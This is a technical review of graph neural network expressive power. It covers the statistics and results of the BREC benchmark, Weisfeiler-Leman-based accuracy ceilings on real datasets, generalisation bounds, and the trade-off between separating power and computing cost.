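The statistic comes from Hotelling's T-squared test, which extends the paired t-test to vectors. For a single output number, T² would be 32(d/s)², where d is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. If d is 0.001 and s is 0.0005, T² is 128, which is strong evidence that the graphs differ. If s is 0.005 instead, T² is 1.28, below the threshold of about 4.2 for a single number.

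If the differences are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, T² is distributed as (q − 1)d/(q − d) times an F-distributed variable with d and q − d degrees of freedom. With Wang and Zhang's settings, the multiplier is 31 × 16/16 = 31. The F-distributed variable then has 16 and 16 degrees of freedom and exceeds about 2.33 with probability 5%, so the threshold for T² is about 72.3.

### A 5% test on 400 pairs

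At the 5% level, a network that cannot separate any pairs would still appear to separate about 20 of the 400. The reliability check hardly changes this, because noise passes it 95% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by the number of tests, lowering the allowed error probability to 0.0125% per pair and raising the threshold to about 228.

The real error rate seems to be much lower than 5%. Wang and Zhang repeated each evaluation with ten random seeds and accepted a model's results only if every reliability check passed. If 5% of the checks failed by chance, the probability of passing 400 in a row would be about one in a billion, so the rounding errors evidently do not behave like the noise the test assumes. Results for PPGN, the network of Maron and colleagues that can theoretically match 3-WL, also suggest a lower rate. PPGN cannot separate the 90 regular pairs that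 3-WL misses, and it produced no false separations among them. At a 5% error rate, four or five would be expected, and the probability of none would be about 1%. Even so, a gap of one or two pairs between models means little, especially since the reported scores are the best of the ten runs.

Wang and Zhang also describe an adaptive threshold, which they did not use for the main results. The threshold is the largest of the 2p statistics obtained by applying the reliability check to p groups of copies of each graph. They calculate the probability of a false separation as 1/2²ᵖ by multiplying 2p probabilities of one half. But these events are not independent, because each involves the same T² for G and H. If the network cannot separate the graphs, each of the 2p + 1 statistics is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of a false separation is 1/(2p + 1). For p = 10 that is 4.8%,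 whereas their formula gives about one in a million.

### Results in 2024

Wang and Zhang tested 16 networks and several exact procedures. For each network, they also ran an exact counterpart, which replaces the trained layers with functions that lose no information. The table shows the number of pairs separated in each category, with the counterpart's total in the last column:

| Model | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total | Exact counterpart |
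|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL test | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 | – |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 | 301 |
| KP-GNN | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 | 291 |
| GSN | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 | 254 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 | 270 |
| SUN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 13 | 223 | 232 |
| DropGNN | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 | 251 |
| OSAN | 56 | 8 | 79 | 5 | 148 | 400 |
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 | 83 |

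KP-GNN uses the vertices at each distance from a given vertex and the edges among them. GSN adds counts of patterns of up to four vertices to message passing. DropGNN and OSAN run the network on copies of the graph with some vertices or edges deleted.

Totals can hide large differences in which pairs two methods separate. I²-GNN separates 11 more pairs than 3-WL overall, but this includes at least 50 regular pairs that 3-WL misses, and it fails on at least 39 CFI pairs that 3-WL separates.

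Graphormer, the transformer that uses shortest-path distances, scores low because in many of the graphs no two vertices are more than two steps apart, so the distances only show which vertices are adjacent. Its exact counterpart separates 83 pairs, so training accounts for very little of the shortfall.

Theory predicts OSAN's result much less well. There is no theoretical limit on what deleting random edges can separate, but the trained network separates only 148 pairs. A random method's score also depends on how many samples it takes. DropGNN separates 177 pairs with 100 samples per graph and 260 with 1,200. Its exact counterpart separates only 251, so either the exact procedure is not a true upper limit or some of the separations are false.

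Some of the printed percentages are wrong, so pair counts are safer to quote. For one exact procedure, the results table gives 99 of 140 regular pairs as 85% instead of 70.7%. For the test that uses shortest-path distances, it gives 14 of 140 as 11.7% instead of 10%, and a 2026 paper that reprints part of the table repeats this error. The introduction gives the lowest network score as 41.5%, but OSAN scores 37% and Graphormer 19.8%.

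### Why PPGN falls short of 3-WL

PPGN separates the same pairs as 3-WL in the first three categories, but only 23 of the 60 CFI pairs that 3-WL separates. The CFI graphs are larger, and the two graphs in each pair differ in the parity of the whole graph. Wang and Zhang labelled every vertex with a complete description of its surroundings within a given radius. With a radius of three, these labels separate all 300 pairs outside the CFI category and none inside it.

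A network therefore has to combine information from distant parts of a CFI graph, which takes several rounds. The 3-WL test itself separates this many pairs after each round:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 193 | 209 | 217 | 264 | 270 |

Only 210 of the pairs that 3-WL separates lie outside the CFI category, so most of the CFI pairs need a fourth round. PPGN had five layers, enough in principle for all five rounds, but it separated 233 pairs, which is between the totals for 3-WL after three and four rounds.

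Wang and Zhang found that adding layers did not keep raising the score. They suggest this is due to over-smoothing, in which the vectors become more alike with each layer. Width may also matter, since the proof that PPGN matches 3-WL uses extremely wide layers, while the tested network had an internal width of 32. The 3-WL limit cannot explain the gap, because another network with the same limit has closed it.

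### How much of BREC later methods solve

That network is FloydNet, which applies attention to pairs of vertices. Yu and colleagues reported in January 2026 that it separates 270 pairs, exactly the ones 3-WL separates. Their version on triples separates 95.0% of the pairs and their version on 4-tuples 99.8%, which correspond to 380 and 399 pairs. Each version again separates the same pairs as the matching test in the hierarchy. All the methods in this table separate every basic and extension pair:

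| Method | Regular (140) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL, FloydNet | 50 | 60 | 270 |
| Graph invariants | 120 | 12 | 292 |
| 3-WL on line graphs | 139 | 60 | 359 |
| 4-WL, FloydNet on triples | 140 | 80 | 380 |
| 5-WL, FloydNet on 4-tuples | 140 | 99 | 399 |

The 20 pairs that FloydNet on triples misses must be the 20 CFI pairs chosen to defeat 4-WL. The version on 4-tuples separates all but one of them. The base graph of the remaining pair must have treewidth at least 5, by the rule that links CFI pairs to treewidth.

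In 2024 Wang and Zhang described BREC as far from saturated, with a best network score of 70.2%. BREC is now barely useful for comparing the strongest methods, but hard graphs are still hard to tell apart. FloydNet reaches the top score by using larger tuples, and each of BREC's largest graphs, with 198 vertices, has about 1.5 billion 4-tuples. For any fixed tuple size, the CFI construction can also produce new pairs that methods using that size cannot tell apart.

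Yang reported in September 2026 that running 3-WL on line graphs, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a vertex, fails to separate 41 pairs. These are the 40 CFI pairs that ordinary 3-WL also fails to separate, and one distance-regular pair. The line-graph test separates all 105 pairs of graphs in SR25, while ordinary 3-WL separates none of them.

The line-graph test and 4-WL each separate some graphs that the other misses. On BREC, however, 4-WL separates every pair that the line-graph test does, plus 21 more. A reader who relied on BREC alone would therefore wrongly conclude that 4-WL is stronger in general.

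### Four numbers per graph

A method can do well on BREC without a neural network. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (May 2026) computed a large collection of invariants for every graph and checked whether any of them differed by more than 0.000001 between the two graphs in a pair. The collection separates 292 pairs, more than any network in the 2024 results. A small neural network trained on these invariants also separates 292.

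Just four of the invariants separate as many pairs as the whole collection:

- the radius, which is the distance from the most central vertex to the vertex furthest from it
- the mean commute time, which is how many steps a random walk takes on average to get from one vertex to another and back
- the magnitude, which measures a graph's effective size from the distances between its vertices
- the analytic torsion, a quantity from topology that combines eigenvalues.

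3-WL determines all distances and commute times, so the first three invariants cannot separate any pair that 3-WL misses. Outside the CFI category, the four invariants separate 280 pairs and 3-WL separates 210. The analytic torsion must therefore separate at least 70 pairs that the other three invariants miss.

Von Moos and colleagues selected the four invariants by repeatedly adding the one that separated the most pairs on BREC. Since they chose and tested the set on the same pairs, the result does not show that these four would do equally well on other hard graphs. Leaving out the invariants that take longest to compute reduces the total by only one pair, to 291.

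The invariants separate only 12 of the CFI pairs, while 3-WL separates 60. Again, the method with the higher total does not necessarily separate every pair that the other does.

### How a score can mislead

Many papers count two graphs as separated if a model's outputs for them differ by more than a fixed cut-off. Wang and Zhang tried this with a cut-off of 0.0001, and PPGN appeared to separate 392 pairs, 122 more than its theoretical limit. It also appeared to separate 189 of 400 graphs from renumbered copies of themselves. A cut-off of 0.1 still produced 107 such errors. When they raised the cut-off to the largest difference seen between isomorphic copies, PPGN separated no pairs. A score based on a fixed cut-off is therefore hard to trust unless the paper also reports how many isomorphic copies the same cut-off separates.

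Some scores also count untested pairs as failures, because Wang and Zhang left out pairs when a network was too slow for the full set. I²-GNN, for example, ran on only 340 pairs, without the 4-vertex-condition graphs and the 40 hardest CFI pairs. It separated 281 of them, which is 70.2% of the full 400 but 82.6% of the 340 it was tested on. No theorem limits I²-GNN to 3-WL, so it might have separated some of the missing pairs too. Graphormer ran only on the 270 pairs that 3-WL separates, but this cannot have lowered its score, because it provably cannot separate the rest.

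Talhi and colleagues tested their readout, which is based on graph symmetries, by running the official protocol on only the first 260 pairs. It separated 56 of them, or 21.5%, whereas summing the vertex vectors separated none. The 140 untested pairs include the whole CFI category, so the score on all 400 could be anywhere from 14% to 49%. The full run was impractical because they estimated that the readout alone would take about 370 hours or more for the slowest 1% of pairs.

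The same paper reports a score of 0.901 on all of BREC. This is the average accuracy of networks trained to tell renumbered copies of two graphs apart, not the share of pairs they separated, and guessing would give 0.5. If every pair scored either 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.901 would mean the networks separated about 80% of the pairs, still far more than in the official run. One difference is that this easier test computes each graph's symmetry information once and reuses it for every renumbered copy, while the official protocol recomputes it.

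Precomputed features can contribute more to a score than the model under test. *Message-passing graph persistence* (Franco, Moura and colleagues, 2026) evaluates descriptors that add a graph's edges step by step and record when components merge and cycles appear. One descriptor separated 3% of the pairs when each vertex's starting value was its number of neighbours, and 49% when it was betweenness, a measure of how many shortest paths pass through the vertex. The paper's new descriptor, which adds message passing, separated 41% to 53% depending on the starting values. An older descriptor without message passing separated 41% to 52% with the same values, so most of the score comes from those values.

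A proof based on BREC can also depend on precomputed information. *Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning* (Pellegrin, Fesser and Weber, 2025) turns each graph into a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two vertices, and computes random-walk probabilities on it. These probabilities separate BREC's first basic pair, but two-step random walks on the original graphs do not. The extra information comes from the conversion to a hypergraph. Separating this one pair is enough to prove that message passing with the new features exceeds 1-WL, but it does not show how many other pairs the features would separate.

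Comparing untrained methods with trained networks causes a different problem. The 3-WL test, the line-graph test and the invariants all give exact results without training, and Franco and colleagues used random weights. Wang and Zhang found that training makes a very uneven difference:

| Network | Pairs separated with random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DropGNN | 8 | 177 |
| DS-GNN, a subgraph network | 80 | 222 |
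| PPGN | 212 | 233 |
| GSN | 254 | 254 |

GSN's score does not change, because the pattern counts already contain all the information it uses. A test of DropGNN without training would miss nearly everything the network can do.

Yang also built a neural version of the line-graph test and ran it with random weights. It separated the same 359 pairs as the exact test, and the results table lists it alongside trained PPGN, which separated 233. Yang's rule for counting a separation differs from the official one in that it uses at most four copies of each graph and requires the smallest difference between the two graphs to exceed the largest difference between copies of either one. A fairer comparison is between the exact line-graph test, which separates 359 pairs, and the exact 3-WL test, which separates 270. The line-graph network separates 126 more pairs than PPGN. Of these, 89 come from the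 advantage of line graphs over ordinary 3-WL, and the other 37 are pairs that PPGN could separate in theory but did not.

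## Deciding whether more separating power helps on real data

Colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs in any BREC pair because Wang and Zhang chose the pairs that way. An ordinary dataset may contain few such pairs or none, and failing to distinguish two graphs does no harm if they have the same label. A practitioner should therefore look for pairs that colour refinement cannot distinguish in the data before trying a stronger model.

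### Counting the confused pairs

We can find a ceiling on a message-passing network's accuracy on a dataset by running colour refinement on all the graphs together, with the vertex labels the network will receive and one round for each of its layers. We then group the graphs that end with the same colour counts. The network gives every graph in a group the same output, so the most it can classify correctly is the number of graphs in the group's most common class. If a group has five molecules and three are toxic, that number is three. Adding these numbers over all groups and dividing by the total number of graphs gives the ceiling.

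Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, computed this ceiling for 11 popular datasets. The table shows seven of them. The percentages for identified graphs leave out graphs that have an isomorphic copy in the dataset. Each remaining graph counts as identified if no other graph shares its colour counts.

| Dataset | Graphs | Share without a copy | Identified, 1 round | Identified, 3 rounds | Accuracy ceiling, 3 rounds |
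|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 188 | 87% | 32.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 4,110 | 97% | 94.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 600 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PROTEINS (proteins) | 1,113 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| REDDIT-B (discussions) | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB-B (film actors) | 1,000 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 88.6% |
| IMDB-M (film actors) | 1,500 | 19% | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

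In eight of the 11 datasets, one round of Weisfeiler-Leman refinement uniquely identifies every graph that has no isomorphic copy in the dataset. After three rounds, only MUTAG still has non-isomorphic graphs that the test can't tell apart. About six graphs are affected, and they don't lower accuracy because each has the same class as the graphs it is confused with.

The ceiling for IMDB-M is only 63.3% because many of its graphs are isomorphic to others that have a different class, and no invariant model can tell those apart from structure alone. Counts of patterns with up to four vertices give exactly the same ceiling. The 0.2% missing from NCI1, about seven molecules, has the same cause. A low ceiling is therefore a reason to use a stronger network only if it rises when an exact isomorphism test replaces colour refinement. Otherwise the model needs more information about each graph, such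 as bond types or the positions of atoms.

Vertex labels can make a large difference. Zopf repeated the calculation with every label removed, which gives these ceilings for NCI1:

| Rounds | With chemical elements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 85.2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Before any rounds of refinement, the colour counts give only the number of atoms of each element, or the total number of atoms if there are no labels. Two rounds of refinement make up for nearly all the missing labels.

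A single unusual atom can separate a difficult pair of molecules. Colour refinement cannot tell decalin from bicyclopentyl, but it can if we replace one carbon atom in each with nitrogen, at a position two bonds from the nearest branching point. Two ring atoms are then exactly three bonds from the nitrogen in decalin, and only one is in bicyclopentyl. Colour refinement detects this difference within three rounds, with the nitrogen serving the same purpose as the mark in a subgraph network.

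In some datasets, only the node labels distinguish one graph from another. Von Moos and colleagues point out that CIFAR10, a set of images that researchers convert to graphs, gives every image the same pixel grid. No test of structure alone, however strong, can separate these graphs, so a network has to use the pixel colours.

An audit of one dataset is a poor guide to another because graph datasets differ in structure. Von Moos and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of 26 datasets a graph came from, using only structural invariants. It was right about 61% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Even after the researchers matched graphs from two molecular datasets on vertex count, edge count and the spread of neighbour counts, classifiers identified the correct dataset in 58% to 89% of cases.

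A high ceiling does not mean that a network will reach it. Zopf fitted one-layer networks to whole datasets, with no test set, to see how close they came. On NCI109, another set of molecules, GIN reached 88.1% against a ceiling of 99.7%, while an ordinary MLP that received the colour counts reached 99.7%. On IMDB-B, GIN reached 73.7% and the MLP reached the ceiling of 88.6%. Training therefore cost GIN far more accuracy than the limits of colour refinement did. (One result cannot be right as described. GIN fitted MUTAG perfectly, although one round of refinement allows at most 95.7%, so that network must have had more layers or more information.)

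Zopf concludes that message-passing networks are expressive enough for these datasets, and that any better results from stronger networks must have another explanation. The first conclusion follows for fitting the graphs already in the dataset, but not necessarily for predicting the classes of new graphs.

### Counting the labellings a network can fit

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way using two classes. If it is high, the family can fit arbitrary labels on many inputs, so doing well on the training data is weaker evidence that a classifier will do well on new data.

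*WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for graphs with a limited number of vertices and finitely many labels, the VC dimension of message-passing networks with L layers equals the number of graphs that L rounds of colour refinement can tell apart. Two graphs with the same colours always receive the same class, so the dimension cannot exceed this number. It reaches the number because a wide enough network can give each distinguishable graph any output.

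For example, there are four unlabelled graphs on three vertices, with zero, one, two and three edges. A network with no layers gives all four the same output, so its VC dimension on them is 1. One layer reveals how many neighbours each vertex has, which is enough to tell the four graphs apart. The VC dimension is then 4, meaning the networks can produce all 16 ways of dividing the graphs into two classes. The six-cycle and the two triangles count as one graph in the VC dimension because these networks can't tell them apart.

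Morris and colleagues compared the number of distinguishable graphs with the gap between training and test accuracy. These are their results for Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules that may or may not cause mutations:

| Layers | Distinguishable graphs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,819 | 77.2% | 75.7% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3,624 | 90.9% | 82.0% | 8.9 |
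| 2 | 4,239 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 4,317 | 99.4% | 82.8% | 16.6 |
| 6 | 4,317 | 99.1% | 83.5% | 15.6 |

The gap between training and test accuracy grows as the number of distinguishable graphs grows, and both level off after three layers. But test accuracy, which is what practitioners care about, also rises. A wider gap is harmless as long as test accuracy doesn't fall.

The other datasets fit the theory less well. In ENZYMES, the number of distinguishable graphs stays at 595 after the first layer, yet the gap grows from 14 points with one layer to 39 with three. Something other than separating power must explain this growth, perhaps the larger number of weights.

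The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for datasets like these. Colour refinement tells apart 4,039 graphs in NCI1, while the training set had about 3,700 molecules. A wide enough network could fit almost any labels on that training set, so VC theory does not guarantee that it learns anything. But the three-layer network classified 83.5% of new molecules correctly. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds do not explain how networks with very many weights generalise.

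According to *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024), which covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, the VC dimension rises with the number of colours in each graph. However, having many different colourings across the training set helps generalisation, because graphs with the same colours are copies of one example.

Rademacher complexity measures a similar risk on one set of training graphs. To compute it, one gives each graph a random label, 1 or −1, and finds the network whose outputs, between −1 and 1, agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average best agreement over all random labellings. It is 1 if the networks can fit every labelling and close to 0 if they can fit almost none.

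Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, proved that the Rademacher complexity is at most √(p/m) for m graphs that fall into p groups, where the graphs in each group have the same colours. Graphs in a group share one output, so their random ±1 labels partly cancel. In a group of s graphs, the absolute value of the labels' sum is at most √s on average. The total over all groups is therefore at most √(pm), and dividing by m gives the bound.

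For the six-cycle and the two triangles, m is 2. A message-passing network can't tell them apart, so p = 1. It fits the random labels perfectly when the two labels match, which happens half the time, and scores zero when they differ, so its complexity is 0.5, below the bound of 0.71. A network that separates the graphs has p = 2 and complexity 1.

Carrasco and colleagues conclude that more expressive power worsens generalisation. Their theorem shows only that the guarantee gets weaker, and they leave experiments to future work. On many real datasets, even the guarantee barely changes. For colour refinement on the whole of NCI1, the bound is √(4,039/4,110), or 0.991. A network that separated all non-isomorphic graphs could raise it to 1 at most. When colour refinement already separates nearly all the graphs in a dataset, the number of groups cannot explain why one network generalises better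 than another.

### When extra power widens the margin

Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, used a finer measure. They represent each graph as a vector that counts the vertices of each colour in each round, scale it to length 1, and look for a flat boundary between the two classes. The margin λ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest vector. If all the vectors lie in a ball of radius r, the VC dimension of classifiers with this margin is proportional to r²/λ², regardless of the number of colours, so doubling the margin divides the VC dimension by four.

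Extra power can help by this measure. The six-cycle and the two triangles have the same vector when their vertices start without labels. If each vertex instead starts with a label showing whether it lies on a triangle, the two graphs share no colours, so their vectors are perpendicular and √2 apart, the largest distance possible for such vectors.

Extra labels can also bring two graphs closer together. In a single round, each graph might have three vertices of a shared colour and four of a colour that the other graph lacks. The colour-count vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) are 1.13 apart after scaling to unit length. If new labels split each group of four into two different groups of two, the vectors become (3, 2, 2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 2, 2), and the distance falls to 0.97. The split makes the counts that differ smaller but leaves the shared count unchanged, so the shared colour has more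 weight after scaling. Franks and colleagues constructed pairs of graphs whose distance shrinks when the test becomes stronger.

They also show that the margin is sure to grow if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs of different classes exceeds the largest increase between graphs of the same class. New features should therefore separate the classes without spreading out the graphs within each class.

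Their artificial dataset shows why an audit of confused pairs is not enough. One round of colour refinement tells apart every pair of graphs in it, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%. But on new graphs with 16 vertices, a classifier using the colour counts scored 46.6% and a message-passing network 47.9%, no better than guessing. After Franks and colleagues added labels for a suitable pattern, both scored 100%. Colour refinement had given each graph a unique description, but the descriptions of graphs in the same class shared nothing that would reveal the class.

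The results on real data are less clear. The table compares colour counts alone with colour counts that start from labels for triangles and squares:

| Dataset | Test accuracy, plain | With patterns | Margin, plain | With patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 34.1% | 40.6% | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| MUTAG | 83.7% | 84.7% | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| PROTEINS | 68.1% | 65.2% | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| PTC_FM | 55.7% | 56.3% | 0.196 | 0.188 |
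| PTC_MR | 54.2% | 55.5% | 0.296 | 0.121 |

The patterns raised accuracy on four datasets, but the margin shrank on all five, so a wider margin cannot explain the gains. The theory assumes that a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, which was not true here because every training accuracy was below 100%. Only the gain on ENZYMES and the loss on PROTEINS are clearly larger than the variation between runs. On PROTEINS, the patterns raised training accuracy from 79.9% to 90.5% while test accuracy fell, which is overfitting. In both datasets, colour refinement already identifies every graph that has no isomorphic copy, so neither change comes from separating more graphs.

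### When extra power hurts

*Graph Representational Learning* tested networks of increasing power on a task with a known answer. Its 3,000 random graphs had label 1 if their combined number of triangles and four-cycles was above the median, and 0 otherwise. All the networks scored over 99% on the training graphs. On new graphs from the simplest random model, in which every edge is equally likely, they scored:

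| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| With triangle counts | 86.6% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph, one mark | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local 2-FGNN | 84.5% |

The paper explains this with a bound on the test error. One main part of the bound grows with the size of the network and its weights, and the other grows with the distance between the test graphs and the training graphs, as measured by the network. If the label depends only on triangles and four-cycles, a network that also detects five-cycles responds to differences unrelated to the label. A new graph may then be far from every training graph by the network's measure, even though one of them is very similar in the ways that matter for the task.

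The bound is on the order of 10,000, while an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound's size cannot predict the error rate and only its trend is informative.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against expressive power than it seems. The network with the best score received the numbers that define the label as inputs, while the Local 2-GNN and the subgraph network had to learn to count triangles and four-cycles. Having the relevant quantity in an easily usable form helped most, and adding unnecessary counts, up to length seven, lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

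Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, describe the choice of how much separating power to use as the usual trade-off between bias and variance. A more complex network can come closer to the right function but needs more data to find it. They add that this analysis suits predictions about whole graphs. The question of which graphs a network can separate does not arise in the same way when the task is to label the vertices of one large graph.

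### How far apart the graphs end up

A Weisfeiler-Leman test shows only whether it distinguishes two graphs, but a network's outputs for those graphs can differ by a lot or by almost nothing. If the difference is tiny, training may never make use of it. GIN's theoretical embedding is an extreme case because it can separate two colours by less than standard floating-point numbers can represent.

One way to turn colour refinement into a distance between two graphs is to match their vertices. At the start and after each round, this method pairs as many vertices as possible with vertices of the same colour in the other graph, then counts the unpaired vertices in both. For graphs of equal size, the sum of these counts is the squared distance given by the Weisfeiler-Leman optimal assignment kernel, a similarity measure introduced by Nils Kriege and colleagues.

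For example, 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane have six carbon atoms each. All of them match at the start and after one round of colour refinement. The second round separates the molecules and leaves only two matching pairs, one of end atoms next to the branching point and one of end atoms farther from it. Four atoms in each molecule are unmatched, for a total of 8.

Hexane, a plain chain of six carbon atoms, is further away. Comparing it with 2-methylpentane leaves two atoms over in each molecule after one round and four after two, so the distance is 4 + 8 = 12. The distance between hexane and 3-methylpentane is also 12. This measure therefore reflects that the two branched molecules resemble each other more than either resembles the chain. Graphs that colour refinement cannot separate have distance 0.

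Franks and colleagues proved that a stronger starting labelling can never reduce this distance, because splitting a colour never creates new matches. However, the distance counts all mismatches equally. After two rounds, the branching atoms of the two methylpentanes count as completely different, although both have three neighbours and only one of those neighbours differs.

The Tree Mover's Distance accounts for such partial similarities. It measures how much work it takes to turn one graph's collection of unfolding trees, one per vertex, into the other's. *Graph Representational Learning* found that GIN was less accurate on molecules further from the training set by this measure. It also proved that a message-passing network's outputs for two graphs differ by at most a Tree Mover's Distance between the graphs times a constant that depends on the network's weights. A network therefore needs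 large weights to give very different outputs for two very similar graphs.

That theorem keeps similar graphs from ending up too far apart, but it does not keep different graphs from ending up too close together. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, requires both. If ρ is a distance between graphs and F(G) is the network's output vector for G, the network is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants c and C such that

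c · ρ(G, H) ≤ ‖F(G) − F(H)‖ ≤ C · ρ(G, H) for all graphs G and H.

The left-hand side ensures that clearly different graphs have clearly different outputs. With c = 0.1, graphs at distance 8 have outputs at least 0.8 apart. Separation in the usual sense only requires the outputs to differ, even if by just 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Sverdlov's network, FSW-GNN, satisfies this condition for suitable graph distances. It replaces the usual sum over neighbours with an aggregation that projects their vectors onto lines and sorts the results, so that multisets far apart stay far apart. He tested it on tasks that require passing information between two distant vertices. Standard message-passing networks failed as the distance grew, but on two of the tasks FSW-GNN stayed at 100% accuracy up to the largest distance tested, 15 steps.

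FSW-GNN separates exactly the same graphs as colour refinement, so its gains come entirely from preserving differences that other networks at the same level can detect in principle but lose in practice. The tasks were designed to expose this loss by making information travel a long way through the graph, which a dataset of small molecules may never require.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

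Suppose a molecule has 23 atoms and 25 bonds, about the average size in ZINC12K, a standard test for predicting a solubility score. One message-passing layer sends 50 messages, one in each direction along every bond. A subgraph network that marks one atom in each copy of the molecule sends 1,150, because it processes 23 copies. PPGN multiplies 12,167 pairs of numbers for each matrix product, and a network on three-element sets adds up 106,260 vectors. Memory grows more slowly, from 23 vectors for the message-passing network to 529 for the subgraph network and PPGN, and 1,771 for the network on three-element sets.

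On ZINC12K, a network based on 3-WL took about 33 times as long to train as Paolino and colleagues' path-based network, so it would have to be much more accurate to justify the extra time. *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compares the computing resources that different methods need. Its comparison favours pattern counts when computation is scarce, because they separate more graphs than colour refinement without adding any messages, though the paper recommends no single compromise. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that networks on tuples have so far not been widely used because of the computing resources they need.

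Von Moos and colleagues offer a cheap way to estimate the possible gain before training any of these networks. They gave XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, four kinds of input:

- the sum of all the vertex features, which ignores nearly all of the structure
- sums of features over wider and wider neighbourhoods, which imitate message passing without any training
- a large collection of graph invariants
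- the four invariants that separate as many BREC pairs as the whole collection.

Comparing the results shows which kind of information a task needs. On BACE, a set of possible drug molecules, summed features did as well as neighbourhood sums and invariants together, so a complex graph network can add little. On BBBP, which covers whether molecules can enter the brain, and on the much larger PCQM4Mv2, neighbourhood sums helped but invariants added almost nothing. On QM9, a set of small molecules with computed quantum properties, invariants improved predictions greatly. On ZINC, invariants alone predicted poorly but still contained information that the features lacked.

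Across the 26 datasets, invariants usually improved summed features more than they improved neighbourhood sums. Neighbourhood sums therefore capture much of the useful structure, even though they are an untrained form of message passing and cannot tell apart more graphs than colour refinement can. Replacing the whole collection of invariants with the best four made the predictions worse. Two sets of features that separate the same hard pairs can still differ in how useful they are for prediction.

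The combination of neighbourhood sums and invariants was not significantly worse than the best published method on three widely used groups of datasets. On new datasets about the maximum flow through a network, it beat every published model. The comparison with published results is imperfect because they usually come from careful manual tuning. Slow models are also harder to tune. In the time XGBoost took to try up to 150 settings, GIN completed at most one. A practitioner with a fixed budget should therefore compare models after equal computing time as well as after equal numbers of trials.

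The choice of baseline can make a gain look much larger than it is. Von Moos and colleagues cite a study in which homomorphism counts clearly beat an older message-passing network on QM9. EquiformerV2, which uses the three-dimensional positions of atoms, outperforms those counts by a factor of roughly 100. For the properties in QM9, atom positions evidently matter far more than a step up the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy.

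### The dispute over the hierarchy

Critics have good evidence that a network's Weisfeiler-Leman level is a poor predictor of its results on common benchmarks. Colour refinement already separates nearly all the graphs in these benchmarks, shortcomings in training often reduce accuracy more than the theoretical limit does, and features with equal BREC scores perform differently. Von Moos and colleagues question whether expressive power should be a main design goal. Franks and colleagues consider graph isomorphism too simple a framework to explain generalisation, although they also found conditions under which more expressive power helps.

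Defenders of more separating power point to tasks that colour refinement provably cannot solve. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* lists counting triangles, distinguishing regular graphs and detecting particular patterns. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, message passing was far less accurate than the Local 2-GNN at counting five-cycles. That difference can matter when predicting chemical properties that depend on ring sizes.

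The two sides are partly answering different questions. An audit like Zopf's tests whether a network could memorise the right answer for every graph in a fixed dataset. Colour refinement usually passes, because real graphs are irregular enough to have unique colours. Defenders of more separating power ask whether the network can compute a rule that also holds for other graphs. If that rule depends on triangles, unique colours do not help, because the network can only memorise an answer for each colouring it has seen or rely on something that correlates with triangles, such as the number of edges.

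In the cycle experiment in *Graph Representational Learning*, message passing fitted almost all the training graphs, so an audit would have found no obstacle, but it did well on new graphs only after it received the cycle counts. Yet the subgraph network, which can compute the rule in principle, did barely better than plain message passing. The result therefore supports both sides, because the missing information mattered a great deal but a higher level in the hierarchy was not enough to supply it.

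A practitioner who suspects that rings matter can test this most easily by adding ring counts to the vertex features and retraining the existing network. If accuracy on new molecules rises, the network lacked useful information, and a more expressive architecture may find other patterns that nobody thought to count. If it doesn't, either the ring sizes were irrelevant or the network could already compute them, and a slower architecture that can count the same rings is unlikely to do better.
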